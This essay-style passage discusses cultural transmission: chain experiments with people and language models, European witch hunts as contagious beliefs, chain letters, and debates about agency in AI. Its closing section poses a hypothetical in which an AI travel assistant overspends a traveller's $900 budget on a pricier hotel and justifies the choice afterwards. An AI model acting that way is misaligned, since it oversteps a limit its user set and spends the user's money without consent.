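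Heyes now finds it plausible that executive functions are more advanced in humans because of better associative learning together with social experience. This brings her closer to Vygotsky than her book did, but the evidence for her new view is weaker than her evidence on imitation. The effect of practice on self-control shows that people can learn to use it better, which no one disputed. Calvinists and Catholics may differ because of how they were brought up, but people also choose whether to stay in a church. Braem and Hommel cite research in which parenting contributes considerably to children's executive functions, but parents with good self-control pass on genes as well as habits.

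One example suggests that culture can reduce flexibility. In a computer task that required no language, baboons, children and semi-nomadic adults from northern Namibia were better than North American adults at switching from a familiar strategy to a better one. Schooling may have taught the North Americans to stick to a method that worked. Flexibility is part of what distinguishes goal-directed action from habit, so other people's teaching can apparently weaken goal-directed action as well as strengthen it.

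Heyes's one immediate reservation was that wild animals also have executive functions, and she wondered how they could get enough of the right kind of social interaction to develop them. A cat that waits at a mousehole is holding back an impulse, although it did not learn to do so from verbal commands. Vygotsky's account might still explain how people come to command themselves in words, but a child must have some ability to wait before she can learn what "wait" means.

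## Experiments that pass stories and languages along a chain

In a transmission chain, each participant learns from what the previous one produced, as in the game of telephone. Changes to a story are hard to explain in everyday life because people hear it from several tellers and may compare versions. In a chain, each person receives only the previous person's version and the experimenter has every version, so any change must have come from what one person did with one version. If several chains change in the same direction, the cause is probably something their members share, because accidental changes would differ from chain to chain.

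The British psychologist Frederic Bartlett introduced the method in *Remembering* (1932). He had people read a story, such as the Native American tale "The War of the Ghosts", and write it down from memory for the next person to read. The retellings became shorter and more conventional, and they lost details that made little sense to English readers. Later experiments showed that a chain can also produce order that was absent at the start.

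### How a random vocabulary became a system

In *Cumulative cultural evolution in the laboratory*, Kirby, Cornish and Smith (2008) taught university students an "alien" language with a word for each of 27 pictures. Each picture showed one of three shapes, in one of three colours, making one of three movements, such as a blue triangle spiralling. The starting words were random strings of two to four syllables, so they gave no clue to their pictures.

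Each student saw 14 of the 27 pictures with their words, six times each, and then typed a word for every picture. These answers became the next student's language, from which the experimenters drew a new random set of 14. The students didn't know that they were learning from another person, and many didn't notice that the test included pictures they had never seen. The students were only trying to copy the language as well as they could.

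Kirby and colleagues ran four chains of ten students. They scored each student's errors from 0, for words identical to the previous student's, to 1, for words as different as possible. The average error fell by about 0.75 between the first and last students. Near the end of some chains, students matched the previous student's word for every picture, including the 13 they hadn't seen.

They could do this partly because the languages had shrunk. By the tenth generation, the four chains had only two, four, five and four different words. But a small vocabulary helps with unseen pictures only if the words follow a pattern, and in one chain we can see how the pattern formed. By the fourth generation, students used *tuge* for everything that moved horizontally and for nothing else. By the sixth, *poi* meant most spiralling things, although blue spiralling triangles and squares were *tupin* and red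 ones *tupim*. One generation later, only the blue triangle and the red square were still exceptions. By the eighth, all spiralling things were *poi*, and bouncing things had different words according to their shape. The language then stayed the same until the end of the chain.

Patterns outlasted exceptions partly because each student saw the words for only 14 of the 27 pictures. A word used for a single picture had a 14 in 27 chance of being shown to the next student, and only about a 1 in 700 chance of being shown to ten students in a row. If a word covered all nine pictures with the same movement, the chance that a student saw none of them was about 1 in 6,500. A student who had seen several things moving horizontally called *tuge* would probably guess the word for the rest correctly.

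A language with two words for 27 pictures is easy to learn but nearly useless for telling someone which picture you mean. To prevent languages like this, Kirby and colleagues ran a second experiment with four new chains. If a student had used one word for several pictures, the researchers showed the next student only one of those pictures with the word. The final languages had between 12 and 23 words, and errors still fell, by about 0.43 on average. In one chain, the words came to have three parts, for colour, shape and movement. By the ninth generation the only exception was *renana*, for a bouncing red circle. A student who knew the parts could form a word for a picture she had never seen.

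The students in the second experiment had the same task as those in the first and no way of knowing what the experimenters had removed. Kirby and colleagues infer that the structure did not come simply from the students' native language, which should have had much the same effect both times. Still, the students did bring expectations of their own. All four chains in the first experiment eventually stopped marking colour, and one student concluded that colour was not important to the aliens. The loss of colour fits other evidence that people expect new words to refer to shape.

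Such expectations can have a large effect even when they are weak in each person. *Language learning, language use and the evolution of linguistic variation* describes two experiments that started with languages containing unpredictable variation, as if English speakers switched between two plural endings for no reason. Each learner had only a slight tendency to make the language more regular, but over a chain of learners the unpredictable variation disappeared.

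### Disgust and the survival of urban legends

The students in these chains had to pass on whatever they had learned, but outside the laboratory people also choose what to repeat. Heath, Bell and Sternberg (2001) studied this choice in *Emotional Selection in Memes*, asking whether urban legends succeed because they seem true and useful or because they arouse emotion. They focused on disgust because it is less obvious that people would want to share disgust than, say, amusement.

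In their first study, 63 students rated 112 legends. The students were more willing to pass on stories that they found plausible, interesting or surprising. They were also more willing to pass on disgusting stories, but only once the researchers had taken plausibility and usefulness into account. The second study, with 42 students, is stronger evidence because the researchers changed the stories. In the mildest version of one legend, a man smells something bad and finds a dead rat in his soda before drinking any. In the most disgusting version, he swallows pieces of the rat. For 10 of the 12 legends, students were more willing to pass on the most disgusting version than the mildest, even though they found those versions less plausible overall.

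People don't always do what they say they would do, so Heath and colleagues also counted how many websites about urban legends listed each of 76 disgusting stories. They scored each story by how many of seven disgusting themes it contained, such as eating something contaminated. With each additional theme, another site was about 20 percent more likely to list the story. The people who ran these sites may have especially liked horrible stories, but they were trying to catalogue the legends that were going around.

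Eriksson and Coultas (2014), in *Corpses, Maggots, Poodles and Rats*, passed stories along chains of people and found that more of the disgusting ones survived, both when people had to recall everything and when they could choose what to read and repeat. Stubbersfield, a psychologist, found a wider effect of emotion. People in chains of three recalled highly emotional legends more accurately, whether the emotion was pleasant or unpleasant.

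In the growth model, a dead rat in a story raises *h*, the rate at which people pass the story on, without making the story truer or more useful. This supports the weakest claim of the meme view. But an individualist can reply that the teller wanted to entertain her friends and succeeded. Heath and colleagues did not investigate why people share disgusting stories, so they can't rule this out.

### The same stories in a language model

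In *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023) gave ChatGPT, which feels no disgust and has no friends to entertain, material from five earlier experiments with people. They asked it to shorten a story, then to shorten its own summary, for three steps in all. They ran five chains for each experiment and recorded which details survived.

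In all five experiments, the model favoured the same kinds of detail as people had. It kept more details that matched gender stereotypes than details that didn't, more bad news than good, and more about relationships than about the weather. In a creation myth, it tended to keep oddities such as hairs turning into spiders. When a story said ambiguously that a man took an old woman's bag, the model usually made him a thief rather than a helper. The advantage for the favoured details ranged from about 6 percentage points for stereotypes to about 52 for threats. The result for threats may partly reflect how useful the warnings were, because the text was a report for a friend who wanted to buy running shoes, and the friend would need to know that the shoes can cause sprained ankles.

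But the model kept gossip better than other social information, while people had kept both equally well. In the human chains, details that contradicted stereotypes had survived better at first than details that fit them, and worse only later. The model favoured details that fit stereotypes from the first step. It made most of its changes in that step, so a single summary would have shown much the same biases.

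### Fifty steps of telephone

Perez, Kovač and colleagues ran far longer chains in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024). They used six models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and versions of Llama and Mistral, all now several generations old. The models received 20 texts written by people, ranging from scientific abstracts to abusive social media comments. The task was to rephrase a text without changing its meaning, write a new one inspired by it, or continue it. The researchers ran five chains of 50 steps for every combination of model, text and task, for a total of 1,800 chains.

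One starting text was an angry message that began by telling its reader he was no friend of the writer's. After GPT-3.5 had rephrased it 50 times, the writer was still ending the friendship, but politely. The message became an appeal for authentic relationships, full of "love and gratitude", in the inspiration chain, and a tribute to a dear friend who had died in the continuation chain.

Perez and colleagues measured each text's toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length, and tested whether chains converged on particular values, which they called attractors after the theory of cultural attraction. For each combination of model and task, they fitted a straight line relating a text's score at the end of a chain to its score at the start:

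final score = *a* + *s* × initial score.

Differences between starting texts survive if *s* is near 1 and nearly disappear if it is near 0. When *s* is between 0 and 1, each repetition of the process moves every score closer to an attractor at *a*/(1 − *s*), and the strength of the attraction is 1 − *s*. Suppose that *a* is 0.4 and *s* is 0.2 for positivity, which runs from −1 to 1. A gloomy text that starts at −0.5 then ends at 0.3, and a cheerful one that starts at 0.9 ends at 0.58. A second chain would bring them to 0.46 and about 0.52, on either side of the attractor at 0.5.

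By this measure, there was an attractor for every model, task and property. Among the properties, attraction was strongest for toxicity, which quickly fell to almost nothing. Among the tasks, it was weakest for rephrasing and strongest for continuing the text. The direction of change could differ between models, and GPT-3.5's texts, for example, became shorter on average while GPT-4o-mini's became longer. The first step didn't always predict later results. In the inspiration task, Mistral's texts were less toxic than the smaller Llama model's after one step but more toxic after nine.

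The word "attractor" may suggest that the final scores were more alike than they were. A low *s* means that a text's starting score no longer predicts its final score, but the final scores may still differ. For instance, the positivity scores of both Llama models gathered around two values, and fitting a single straight line can put the attractor between them, where few texts end up. The continuation task also builds in forgetting, because each model passed on only its own continuation and the original words were gone after one step. Perez and colleagues partly addressed this by asking one model for new texts with changes ranging from "very minor" to "radical". More freedom again led to stronger attraction, except for length.

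Perez and colleagues scored the texts with software, which can't measure how the changes affect readers. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) also passes texts along chains of models that all follow one fixed instruction, but then has people read the results to measure how the accumulated changes affect their perception, trust and judgement.

### Shared psychology or human text

Psychologists often use evolution to explain people's preference for gossip and information about threats, since missing a danger could be fatal and knowing who is allied with whom is useful. Acerbi and Stubbersfield point out that a language model has no such history. They think its biases come from its training text, which contains what people had already found worth repeating. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* further concludes that the biases psychologists observe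 in laboratories also operate in ordinary culture. If so, a model's summary is some indirect evidence about human psychology.

Copying text and having a psychology are less distinct than they seem. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* considers the possibility that models copy human reasoning mistakes from their training text, and notes that people also learn much by imitation. People might get some of their biases partly from hearing others talk. Experiments that pass stories along chains of adults can't settle whether they do, because every adult has already spent a lifetime hearing stories.

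The models are also less like people than the first results suggested. ChatGPT tended to keep bad news when it shortened stories, but in Perez and colleagues' chains the freer tasks produced more positive texts than rephrasing did. *Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story* suggests how both findings could be true. Acerbi and Stubbersfield measured which original details survived, not what the model added. A reteller could keep the bad news and add enough cheerful material to leave the overall mood unchanged. People added more new material than ChatGPT did, and some retold a story from another character's point of view, even late in a chain.

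Developers' choices also influence the results. Perez and colleagues compared two models before and after the extra training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. This training seemed to strengthen the pull away from toxicity, though the models ended up at similar levels of toxicity without it. A tribute to a dead friend may therefore reflect what companies want from a chatbot as well as what people like to write.

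A simpler explanation for the languages is that any learner with limited examples does better with a regular system. In *Searching for Structure* (2024), language models learned an artificial language in a chain that began with random words. In a sample vocabulary from that study, words for two objects end in *-pepi* and words for three end in *-pitite*, much like the three-part words in the students' second experiment. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) applies the same theory to models that learn from earlier models' output, where common expressions can crowd out rare ones. It reports that the models regularised language almost as much as people. However, these models had already learned human languages, which are full of regular endings, so they can't show what a learner without that experience would do.

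### Chains that include both people and models

Mixed chains can help show whether people keep what a machine introduces. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) compares chains in which generations of people learn from one another, some starting with an AI system and others made up only of people. The machine's strategy for the task was counterintuitive, so people were unlikely to discover it themselves. The researchers predicted that people in the chains with AI would do better even in the last generation, and would describe the strategy more often in their own words. The second prediction matters for agency because someone who can say why a strategy works may be keeping it for that reason, whereas the students who learned *tuge* had no reason to prefer it to any other word.

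*What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) divides the writing of a story into planning, drafting, reviewing and revising. In one of its studies, which produced 286 stories, a person did one of these jobs and AI did the other three. This design can test whether a person has more influence at the beginning, by choosing the plan, or at the end, by revising what the models wrote. It is less suited to finding attractors, because each story passes through only four stages, each with a different task.

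### Whether a good fit is evidence of goals

The alien languages came to suit their learners although nobody planned it. Each student tried to copy the language, and the structure arose from the similar mistakes they made. Similarly, people who cut across a field to save time wear a path that suits other walkers, without intending to make one. *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure* says that a culturally transmitted system will "spontaneously adapt to aid its own survival". Like Dawkins's talk of selfish genes, this describes an effect rather than a purpose.

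Kirby and colleagues' second experiment used new chains, so no language changed its behaviour when reusing words stopped working. This weakens a comparison that a defender of ideas as agents could draw between the languages, which took another form under the new rule, and a rat giving up a lever that no longer brings anything it wants. Suppose the experimenters had suddenly applied the new rule to the language with only two words. The next student would have seen at most two pictures with words, and would have had to invent words for the rest. Later students might have built a new system out of her guesses, but the old language would have contributed only its two words.

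Dennett might answer that it is still useful to treat the language as if it wanted people to learn it. Treating it this way predicts that the languages would become easier to learn, and even that they would keep more words under the second rule. It doesn't predict that the students in the first experiment would stop marking colour but keep marking movement. Predicting that requires knowing what the students expected words to mean, and someone who knows that, and how many pictures each student saw, no longer needs to mention what the language wants.

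The experiments also give less support to competition between memes than the word "adapt" suggests. Each chain carried one language, so no language spread at the expense of another. Words competed in a sense, since a word that covered more pictures was more likely to reach the next student, but the students' guesses also accounted for much of the change. Heath and colleagues provide better evidence of competition, because people preferred some versions of a legend to others, but the outcome still depended on those people's preferences.

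### Why chains may exaggerate change

People learn most things from more than one person. If each teller has a 10 percent chance of dropping a detail, someone who hears five independent tellers and believes the majority will miss it less than 1 percent of the time. Experiments show that extra teachers also help with practical skills. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* describes a study in which groups learning difficult tasks, such as tying complex knots, improved much more over the generations when each learner could watch five people instead of one.

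The instructions can also force change. Acerbi and Stubbersfield told ChatGPT to make each story shorter and to omit information if necessary, so some detail had to be lost. Perez and colleagues used the same model at every step of their main chains, so the same tendencies shaped the story 50 times. When a story passes through 50 people, their habits differ, and some of the effects may cancel out. These chains also gave no access to the original, whereas a singer can look up the words of a song. Kirby and colleagues withheld about half the language from every student and gave them no one to speak it with, so a word that would have been useful in conversation had no advantage unless the experimenters gave it one.

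Some chains pass on a behavior without changing it in any important way. Kirby and colleagues describe an experiment by Horner and others in which chimpanzees and children learned to open a puzzle box by watching the previous individual in the chain. The box could be opened in two ways, and after as many as ten individuals, the last still used the way the first had seen. Both ways worked and were easy to copy, so no learner had any reason to switch.

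## Historical records of ideas that harmed the people who spread them

The languages and urban legends in the chain experiments did almost no harm to the people who passed them on. The meme view matters most when an idea spreads even though it harms the people who hold it. Experimenters can't ethically arrange that, so the evidence has to come from history. Hofhuis and Boudry (2019), in *‘Viral’ Hunts?*, examine the European witch persecutions, which killed tens of thousands of people between about 1430 and 1750. They argue that beliefs about witches became well suited to persecution without anyone planning it, and that nobody gained enough from the trials to explain why they continued.

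### How one trial led to another

Europeans had long feared harmful magic. In the fifteenth century, people in the western Alps began to combine this fear with other ideas, and the combination spread. People who held the new view believed that a witch had made a pact with the Devil, usually by having sex with him, and that he had given her the power to kill livestock and ruin harvests. They thought she flew at night to distant gatherings, called sabbats, to worship him with other witches.

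These beliefs made accusations hard to disprove. Witches supposedly did everything in secret, so a lack of witnesses proved nothing. Witchcraft also counted as an exceptional crime, so the normal limits on torture did not apply. Torture produced confessions, which seemed to confirm that witches existed. Interrogators assumed that a woman who confessed to attending a sabbat had seen who else was there, and they made her name them. Because people believed witches could fly, those she named might live in any town.

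How far a hunt spread depended heavily on how many people each suspect named. If each suspect names 20 people and the court tries one in 40 of those named, each trial leads to half a trial more on average, and a hunt that starts with one trial ends after about two. If each suspect names 60 people and the court tries them at the same rate, each trial leads to 1.5 more, and the hunt grows until the court runs out of suspects or changes its methods.

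The witch hunt in and around the German city of Trier reached its height around 1590. Years of bad weather had already started rumours of witchcraft when a boy described visiting a sabbat and seeing people from the city there. Before this hunt, interrogators had usually been satisfied with up to 20 names from a suspect, but one suspect in this hunt named 60. Courts lowered their standards of proof, and hundreds of people were burned. They included Dietrich Flade, the president of the university, who had supervised witch trials. After his death, officials who doubted the charges probably had good reason to keep quiet.

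News sheets and sermons carried the story across Germany. Peter Binsfeld, a bishop who had taken part, wrote a manual on persecuting witches. Readers elsewhere came to expect large sabbats and to accept children's testimony, and similar hunts followed in cities such as Bamberg and Würzburg. In Holland, people who believed in the sabbat at all imagined something like a modest local dance, and a hunt there seldom led to more than a few executions. Hofhuis and Boudry infer that beliefs which happened to cause large hunts got more publicity, and so more believers. According to *A witchcraft triangle*, the same ideas about the Devil and witches appeared at North Berwick in Scotland about ten years after Trier, and at Vardø in Norway about 30 years after that.

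The contrast with Holland is good evidence that versions of the belief differed. There is also some evidence that nobody designed the most dangerous version. Heinrich Kramer, a Dominican friar, published the *Hammer of Witches* in 1487 to persuade others to hunt witches, but he mentioned the sabbat only in passing. Hofhuis and Boudry suggest that he didn't realise how useful the sabbat would be. A long lull in persecution followed his book, yet printers brought out 13 more editions by 1520, so a belief about witches could reach many readers without a large hunt to publicise it.

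The evidence that the more contagious versions displaced the others is weaker. Hofhuis and Boudry describe several hunts that inspired more hunts, including one at Wiesensteig in 1562 that killed 62 people after reports of a sabbat with dozens of witches. They don't check whether towns that heard such reports began large hunts more often than other towns did.

### Whether anyone gained

The American anthropologist Marvin Harris thought the witch-hunts were "too well designed" to lack a practical purpose. He proposed that the rich had encouraged poor people to blame witches rather than the rich for their troubles. Other scholars suggested that men used the trials to keep women subordinate, that courts wanted the victims' money, or that hunting a common enemy relieved tensions in a community.

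Hofhuis and Boudry reject the idea that witch hunts generally served to subdue women or the poor, enrich the persecutors, or relieve tensions. In the surviving documents, persecutors warn one another about witches and discuss how to stop them, but they don't discuss how to subdue women or the poor. If they had hidden such a motive, it should still show in who died and who accused them. But about a quarter of the victims were men, women often made the accusations, and members of the elite accused one another. Trials were expensive, and the victims' property rarely went to the persecutors. The hunts didn't relieve tensions either. Trier's hunts, for example, gave it a reputation as a city full of sinners, which its Protestant rivals were happy to spread.

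Hofhuis and Boudry also reject the theory that witch-hunting spread because it helped some groups outcompete others. Large hunts seldom struck the same place twice, and they rose and fell too quickly for whole communities to replace one another. Like Harris, who assumed that somebody must have benefited, Hofhuis and Boudry look for a beneficiary. They conclude that it was the belief itself, though they say plainly that a belief has no real interests. Their conclusion comes close to the stories about hidden agents that Godfrey-Smith warned against.

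Their evidence is strong evidence against a conspiracy, but weaker evidence against explaining the hunts by what people wanted, because people act on the benefits they expect, even if they never get them. A farmer who falsely believes that his neighbour sent the hail still has an obvious reason to want her stopped, because he wants to protect his crops.

### Rival churches and weak courts

Leeson and Russ (2017), in *Witch Trials*, explain the trials by the churches' interests, without assuming a conspiracy. They argue that after the Reformation, Catholic and Protestant churches competed for followers by showing that they could protect people from the Devil. Many people already wanted the authorities to punish witches, so a public execution was an effective way to advertise this protection. The Catholic Church had little need to advertise in the Middle Ages because it had few rivals. After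 1648, when the Peace of Westphalia largely fixed the religion of each territory in the Holy Roman Empire, there were fewer followers to win.

To test this, Leeson and Russ collected records of 43,240 people tried for witchcraft in 21 European countries. They measured religious competition using the locations and dates of 424 battles in the wars of religion. They found more trials where and when competition was more intense, and concluded that weather, income and the strength of the state were unimportant by comparison. Germany had the largest share of both, with 38 percent of the people tried and about a quarter of the battles.

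Other countries fit less well. Switzerland tried far more people for its population than any other country in the data but had only four of the battles. The Netherlands had 54 battles and Spain had eight, yet they tried similar numbers per million inhabitants, 246 and 229. Battles are an imperfect measure of religious competition, since churches could compete fiercely where there was little fighting, as they did in Switzerland.

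Leeson and Russ also discuss Johann von Schönenberg, archbishop of Trier during the great hunt. His Protestant neighbours were more powerful, and he supported witch-hunting especially in places where he was trying to extend his authority. Hofhuis and Boudry point out that the hunt damaged the city's reputation and endangered the authorities' positions. But rulers often adopt policies that backfire, and what they hoped to gain still explains why they adopted them.

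Rivalry and contagion can also work together. In 1628, Protestants at Wertheim asked their count to prosecute more witches because Catholic Bamberg and Würzburg had begun to root them out. The Protestants took their example from elsewhere, as Hofhuis and Boudry would expect, and rivalry may explain why they were so anxious to follow it.

Another explanation is that weak courts allowed trials that stronger ones would have stopped. Johnson and Koyama (2014), in *Taxes, Lawyers, and the Decline of Witch Trials in France*, note that local judges had to depart far from the formal rules of evidence to prosecute a witch. In a 2011 version of the paper, they compared witch trials and tax receipts across 21 French regions and found that the growth of the tax-collecting state could explain much of the decline in trials. They argue that higher taxes led to better legal institutions. This conflicts with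 Leeson and Russ's finding that the strength of the state mattered little, though Johnson and Koyama studied only France, while Leeson and Russ studied 21 countries.

The effect of courts is compatible with a contagious belief. If suspects each name 60 people but a stricter court tries only one in 100 of those named, each trial leads to 0.6 more on average and the hunt dies out. Local quarrels are also compatible with it. Hofhuis and Boudry accept that jealousy and family feuds led to particular accusations but doubt that they explain the scale of the hunts. They are probably right, because villages have quarrels in every century. A feud can explain why a man accused a particular neighbour, but not why a court then asked her whom she had met at the sabbat.

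### Two ways to explain a judge

In *The cultural and the agentic* (2018), the behavioural scientist Daniel Nettle contrasts two ways of explaining social life. "Cultural" explanations treat people's actions as the result of their society's rules, while "agentic" ones treat the rules as the result of what people want in their circumstances. His example is that nobody haggles over bread at his local bakery. The cultural explanation is that fixed prices are the custom there. The agentic explanation is that customers don't want a long discussion about every loaf, and that the baker values their return more than an extra pound from somebody desperate.

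There are two ways to explain why a judge near Trier would order the torture of a woman after a hailstorm. The cultural explanation is that he learned from manuals and sermons what witches do and how a judge should deal with them. The agentic explanation is that he wants to protect the harvest, satisfy his frightened neighbours and avoid suspicion himself, and torturing her seems to serve all three aims. The agentic explanation takes for granted his belief that she can summon hail, which he could hardly have invented alone. But the cultural explanation doesn't explain why he or his successors would ever stop torturing suspected witches.

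Nettle considers this inability to explain change the main weakness of cultural explanations. The people of Trier did change. A few decades later, people writing in the city's records looked back on the hunt with anguish, and the city never again held trials on that scale. From the 1630s hunts generally became milder, as critics of the trials grew more numerous and argued better. Hofhuis and Boudry compare this to a population that becomes immune after a deadly epidemic, but people don't become immune to a virus through argument. Nettle emphasises that people often change a rule by giving one another reasons to, which better describes what these critics did.

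Nettle prefers the economist Herbert Gintis's theory, which combines the two. On this theory, people want things for themselves and for others, also want to follow rules because they are the rules, and weigh these wishes against one another. A judge could therefore enforce the law on witches because it was the law, then turn against it when it did too much harm.

Nettle also warns that scholars tend to explain distant people by their culture but themselves by their reasons. A scholar who thinks that early modern judges picked up their beliefs from other people, but that he accepted his own theory because of the evidence, should explain why the judges were different. They also had evidence, hundreds of confessions, though torture had made it worthless.

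### A family tree of chain letters

Chain letters are a simpler case because they include instructions to copy them. Bennett, Li and Ma (2003), in *Chain Letters and Evolutionary Histories*, studied 33 versions of a letter that promised good luck to people who passed it on and threatened those who didn't with misfortune or death. Their *Chain Letters Home Page* (1999) gives the texts, which Bennett collected between 1980 and 1995. People apparently photocopied each letter until it was barely legible, and then somebody retyped it with mistakes.

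To work out which letters were most closely related, the researchers used a program that compresses files, partly by finding repeated passages. Two letters with much text in common take up less space when the program compresses them together. If *C*(*x*) is the compressed size of letter *x*, and *C*(*xy*) is the size of *x* and *y* compressed together, then

relatedness = [*C*(*x*) + *C*(*y*) − *C*(*xy*)] / *C*(*xy*).

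Scores range from 0 for letters with nothing in common to 1 for identical letters. Two letters that compress to 800 characters each, and to 1,000 when compressed together, score 0.6. The method works even if somebody has rearranged the sentences, which causes errors in methods that line up two texts in order. The researchers used other software to turn the scores into a family tree and placed its root near one of the oldest dated letters.

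Many changes along the branches made little difference to the message. "The Netherlands" became "New England", and General Welch became Gene Welch. The money he received went from $775,000 to $7,755,000 and then to $7,755. In most of the older letters the general lost his life, but in later ones Gene lost his wife, and "his death" became "her death" to match. A typist may have noticed that the sentence no longer made sense and fixed it, much as Sperber would expect. One letter combined details from two branches, so its writer probably had two versions.

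Bennett and colleagues report that the parts a letter needed to spread did not change. Selection would produce this result, because a letter without the request for copies would have been unlikely to reach Bennett. But a typist who understood the letter would also be unlikely to leave out its main point. On one branch, somebody added the phrase "provided you in turn send it back out". The phrase seems likely to encourage copying, but the tree shows only that later letters inherited it, not that people copied them more often. Other letters lost the sentence saying no one should break the chain, and people still copied them.

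Someone who mails 20 copies of a chain letter to avoid bad luck is acting for a goal, even though her fear came from the letter. The letter's threats explain why she has that goal, but they don't show that she lacks goals of her own, because they would have no effect on someone who didn't mind misfortune.

### The ideas that left no record

Bennett and colleagues are certain that many chain letters died out because too many people threw them away. The texts of those letters are probably lost, so nobody can compare them with the ones that survived. Records of witch beliefs have the same gap. ProSocial World's *Witch hunting a lethal cultural virus* says that new variants of witch belief continually appeared and that most quickly vanished. That is plausible, but a rumour that frightened one village for a month and led to no trial would seldom leave a written record. The milder beliefs in Holland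 are useful because some record of them survives, but they can't represent all the beliefs that failed.

Scholars also choose their cases knowing how they turned out. Suppose 1,000 versions of a belief each have a 1 percent chance of becoming common, for reasons unrelated to their content. About ten will become common, and a historian who studies only those ten can probably find something striking in each. Hofhuis and Boudry rule out chance because the witch beliefs seem too well suited to spreading, but they judged this after learning which beliefs had spread. For a stronger test, scholars could choose the features in advance and check whether they predict which beliefs spread, using a sample that includes beliefs that never led to a large hunt. The same caution applies to AI personas whose users post on their behalf, because the personas that attract attention are the ones that spread.

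It is also hard to rule out that a belief benefited some of the people who held it. Hofhuis and Boudry acknowledge that confiscated property may have enriched a few people at Trier, and Binsfeld's manual became a well-known reference work. The witch hunts may have harmed most believers while benefiting the few who wrote the manuals and ran the courts. If those few did most of the spreading, their interests could explain much of the belief's success, even though it was a disaster for the city.

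## Arguments about where agency lies in a language model

Suppose a traveller asks a travel company's AI model to book a weekend in Lisbon, "somewhere nice", for no more than $900. The company has connected the model to booking sites and lets it charge the traveller's card. The first flight the model tries has sold out, so it finds one from a different airport. It books a hotel overlooking the river, which brings the total to $1,240, and tells the traveller that the view seemed worth the extra money.

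When a language model working as a travel assistant overspends, there are at least six possible answers to who or what overspent. It could be the network, which computed every word, or the persona, the obliging assistant who seems to have written the message. It could be the traveller and the model together, since the traveller supplied the goal and the model supplied the means, or the company, which let the model charge a card without asking. Some writers would point to the culture behind the training text, in which people on holiday often decide to pay more for a view. Others would say that no agent overspent, just as market prices can rise without anybody deciding to raise them.

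These answers conflict only if they are about the same level of agency. On the ascription view, the agent is whoever people hold to account, probably the company, but that view doesn't explain what searched for a second airport. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) list seven capacities that come in degrees, including having goals, planning and learning from results, rather than giving a single yes or no. By their standard, even a robotic vacuum cleaner has a little agency. They note that people still set most of AI systems' final goals, while the systems form sub-goals and plans. Here the traveller chose Lisbon and the limit, and the model chose the airport and the hotel.

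Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, prefer a threshold, counting a system as an agent only if its actions and goals depend partly on what it has learned and done as an individual. A cat that has come to like pushing mugs off tables meets this threshold. They concluded that the language models of the time did not, but that adding memory and tools might change this. The booking model would come closer to meeting it if it kept a record of the traveller's complaint and used it next time.

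### Catalogues and markets

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues argue in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (*Science*, 2025) that people should not think of large models primarily as intelligent agents. They compare the models with two kinds of older technology. Writing, print and internet search let people use what others have found out. Markets, bureaucracies and elections condense information so that people can act together without knowing all of it. Someone buying coffee, for example, needs to know the price but not the state of the harvest.

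On this account, a large model condenses an enormous body of text and recombines it on request. Someone who uses a chatbot to write a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants. A traveller who asks it about hotels in Lisbon is dealing with people who reviewed them or explained why they had paid for the view. The model seems like an agent because people find it hard to think about such large systems any other way, just as they talk about what "the market" wants. Storytellers have long passed on information through invented characters, and Farrell and colleagues call chatbots the successors to Hercules, Anansi and Peter Rabbit.

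They say real agents perceive a changing world, build models of it, revise those models as evidence accumulates and come up with new goals. They accept that a machine could do this one day, but deny that making language models larger will achieve it.

One of the four, the statistician Cosma Shalizi, is blunter on his own. In Shalizi (2025), *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions*, he describes a language model as a probability model of sequences of symbols. Such a model can give the probability of a whole text by multiplying the probability of each word given the words before it:

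*P*(*w*₁, *w*₂, *w*₃, …) = *P*(*w*₁) × *P*(*w*₂ | *w*₁) × *P*(*w*₃ | *w*₁, *w*₂) × …

A prompt supplies the first words of a text, and the model samples the rest. Telling the model to be an agent therefore only makes it produce the kind of text that would follow a description of an agent. Shalizi denies that language models have goals even in the way a thermostat does, and he thinks fearing them makes about as much sense as having nightmares about a library's card catalogue running wild.

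Suppose that after reading the request and a list of hotels, the model has a 30 percent chance of overspending by choosing the river hotel and a 70 percent chance of choosing a cheaper one. We could estimate the same odds for a human travel agent without concluding that she had no goals. A better test of whether the model has goals is whether it becomes less likely to choose the river hotel when the traveller adds that the rent is due.

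The thermostat comparison also changes once a model can act. A thermometer has no goal, but connected to a heater, it becomes part of a device that keeps a room at 20 degrees. The network in the booking model produces only text. The company's software sends some of that text to booking sites as instructions and adds their replies to the network's next input, which is how a sold-out flight led to another search. Shalizi's description is still true of the network, but the network and the software together form a loop much like the thermostat's.

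Shalizi recounts how Herbert Simon and Allen Newell used people to run a computer program in January 1956. They had written the program to prove theorems in logic, but their computer had not arrived, so they gave index cards to Simon's wife, his three children and some graduate students. Each person carried out one part of the program when called on. Together they proved theorems that none of them proved alone, although by Simon's account they were hardly responsible for what they were doing. Shalizi uses the story to show how alike an organisation and a computer program can be. It also suggests that a system could pursue a goal even if none of its parts has one.

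### What a simplification leaves out

Farrell and Shalizi developed the social side of the argument in *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026). They call it a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making. They would rather ask what a technology leaves out when it simplifies the world, and who loses as a result. In nineteenth-century Chicago, for example, traders sorted grain into a few grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect every load. The owners of grain elevators could mix good grain with worse until the mixture just qualified for a higher grade, and farmers felt cheated but had trouble explaining how.

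A travel company that earns commission on hotels could benefit if its model took "nice" to mean "expensive". A traveller would do better to ask about the commission than about the model's motives. This is a good reason to study the company, but it doesn't show that the model has no goals, since a dishonest firm's employees can have goals of their own.

Farrell and Shalizi also say that language models are not optimizers, although developers use optimization to train them. Optimization also cannot determine how to balance aims that have no common measure, such as comfort and cost. That would excuse the booking model if the traveller hadn't already settled that balance by setting a limit.

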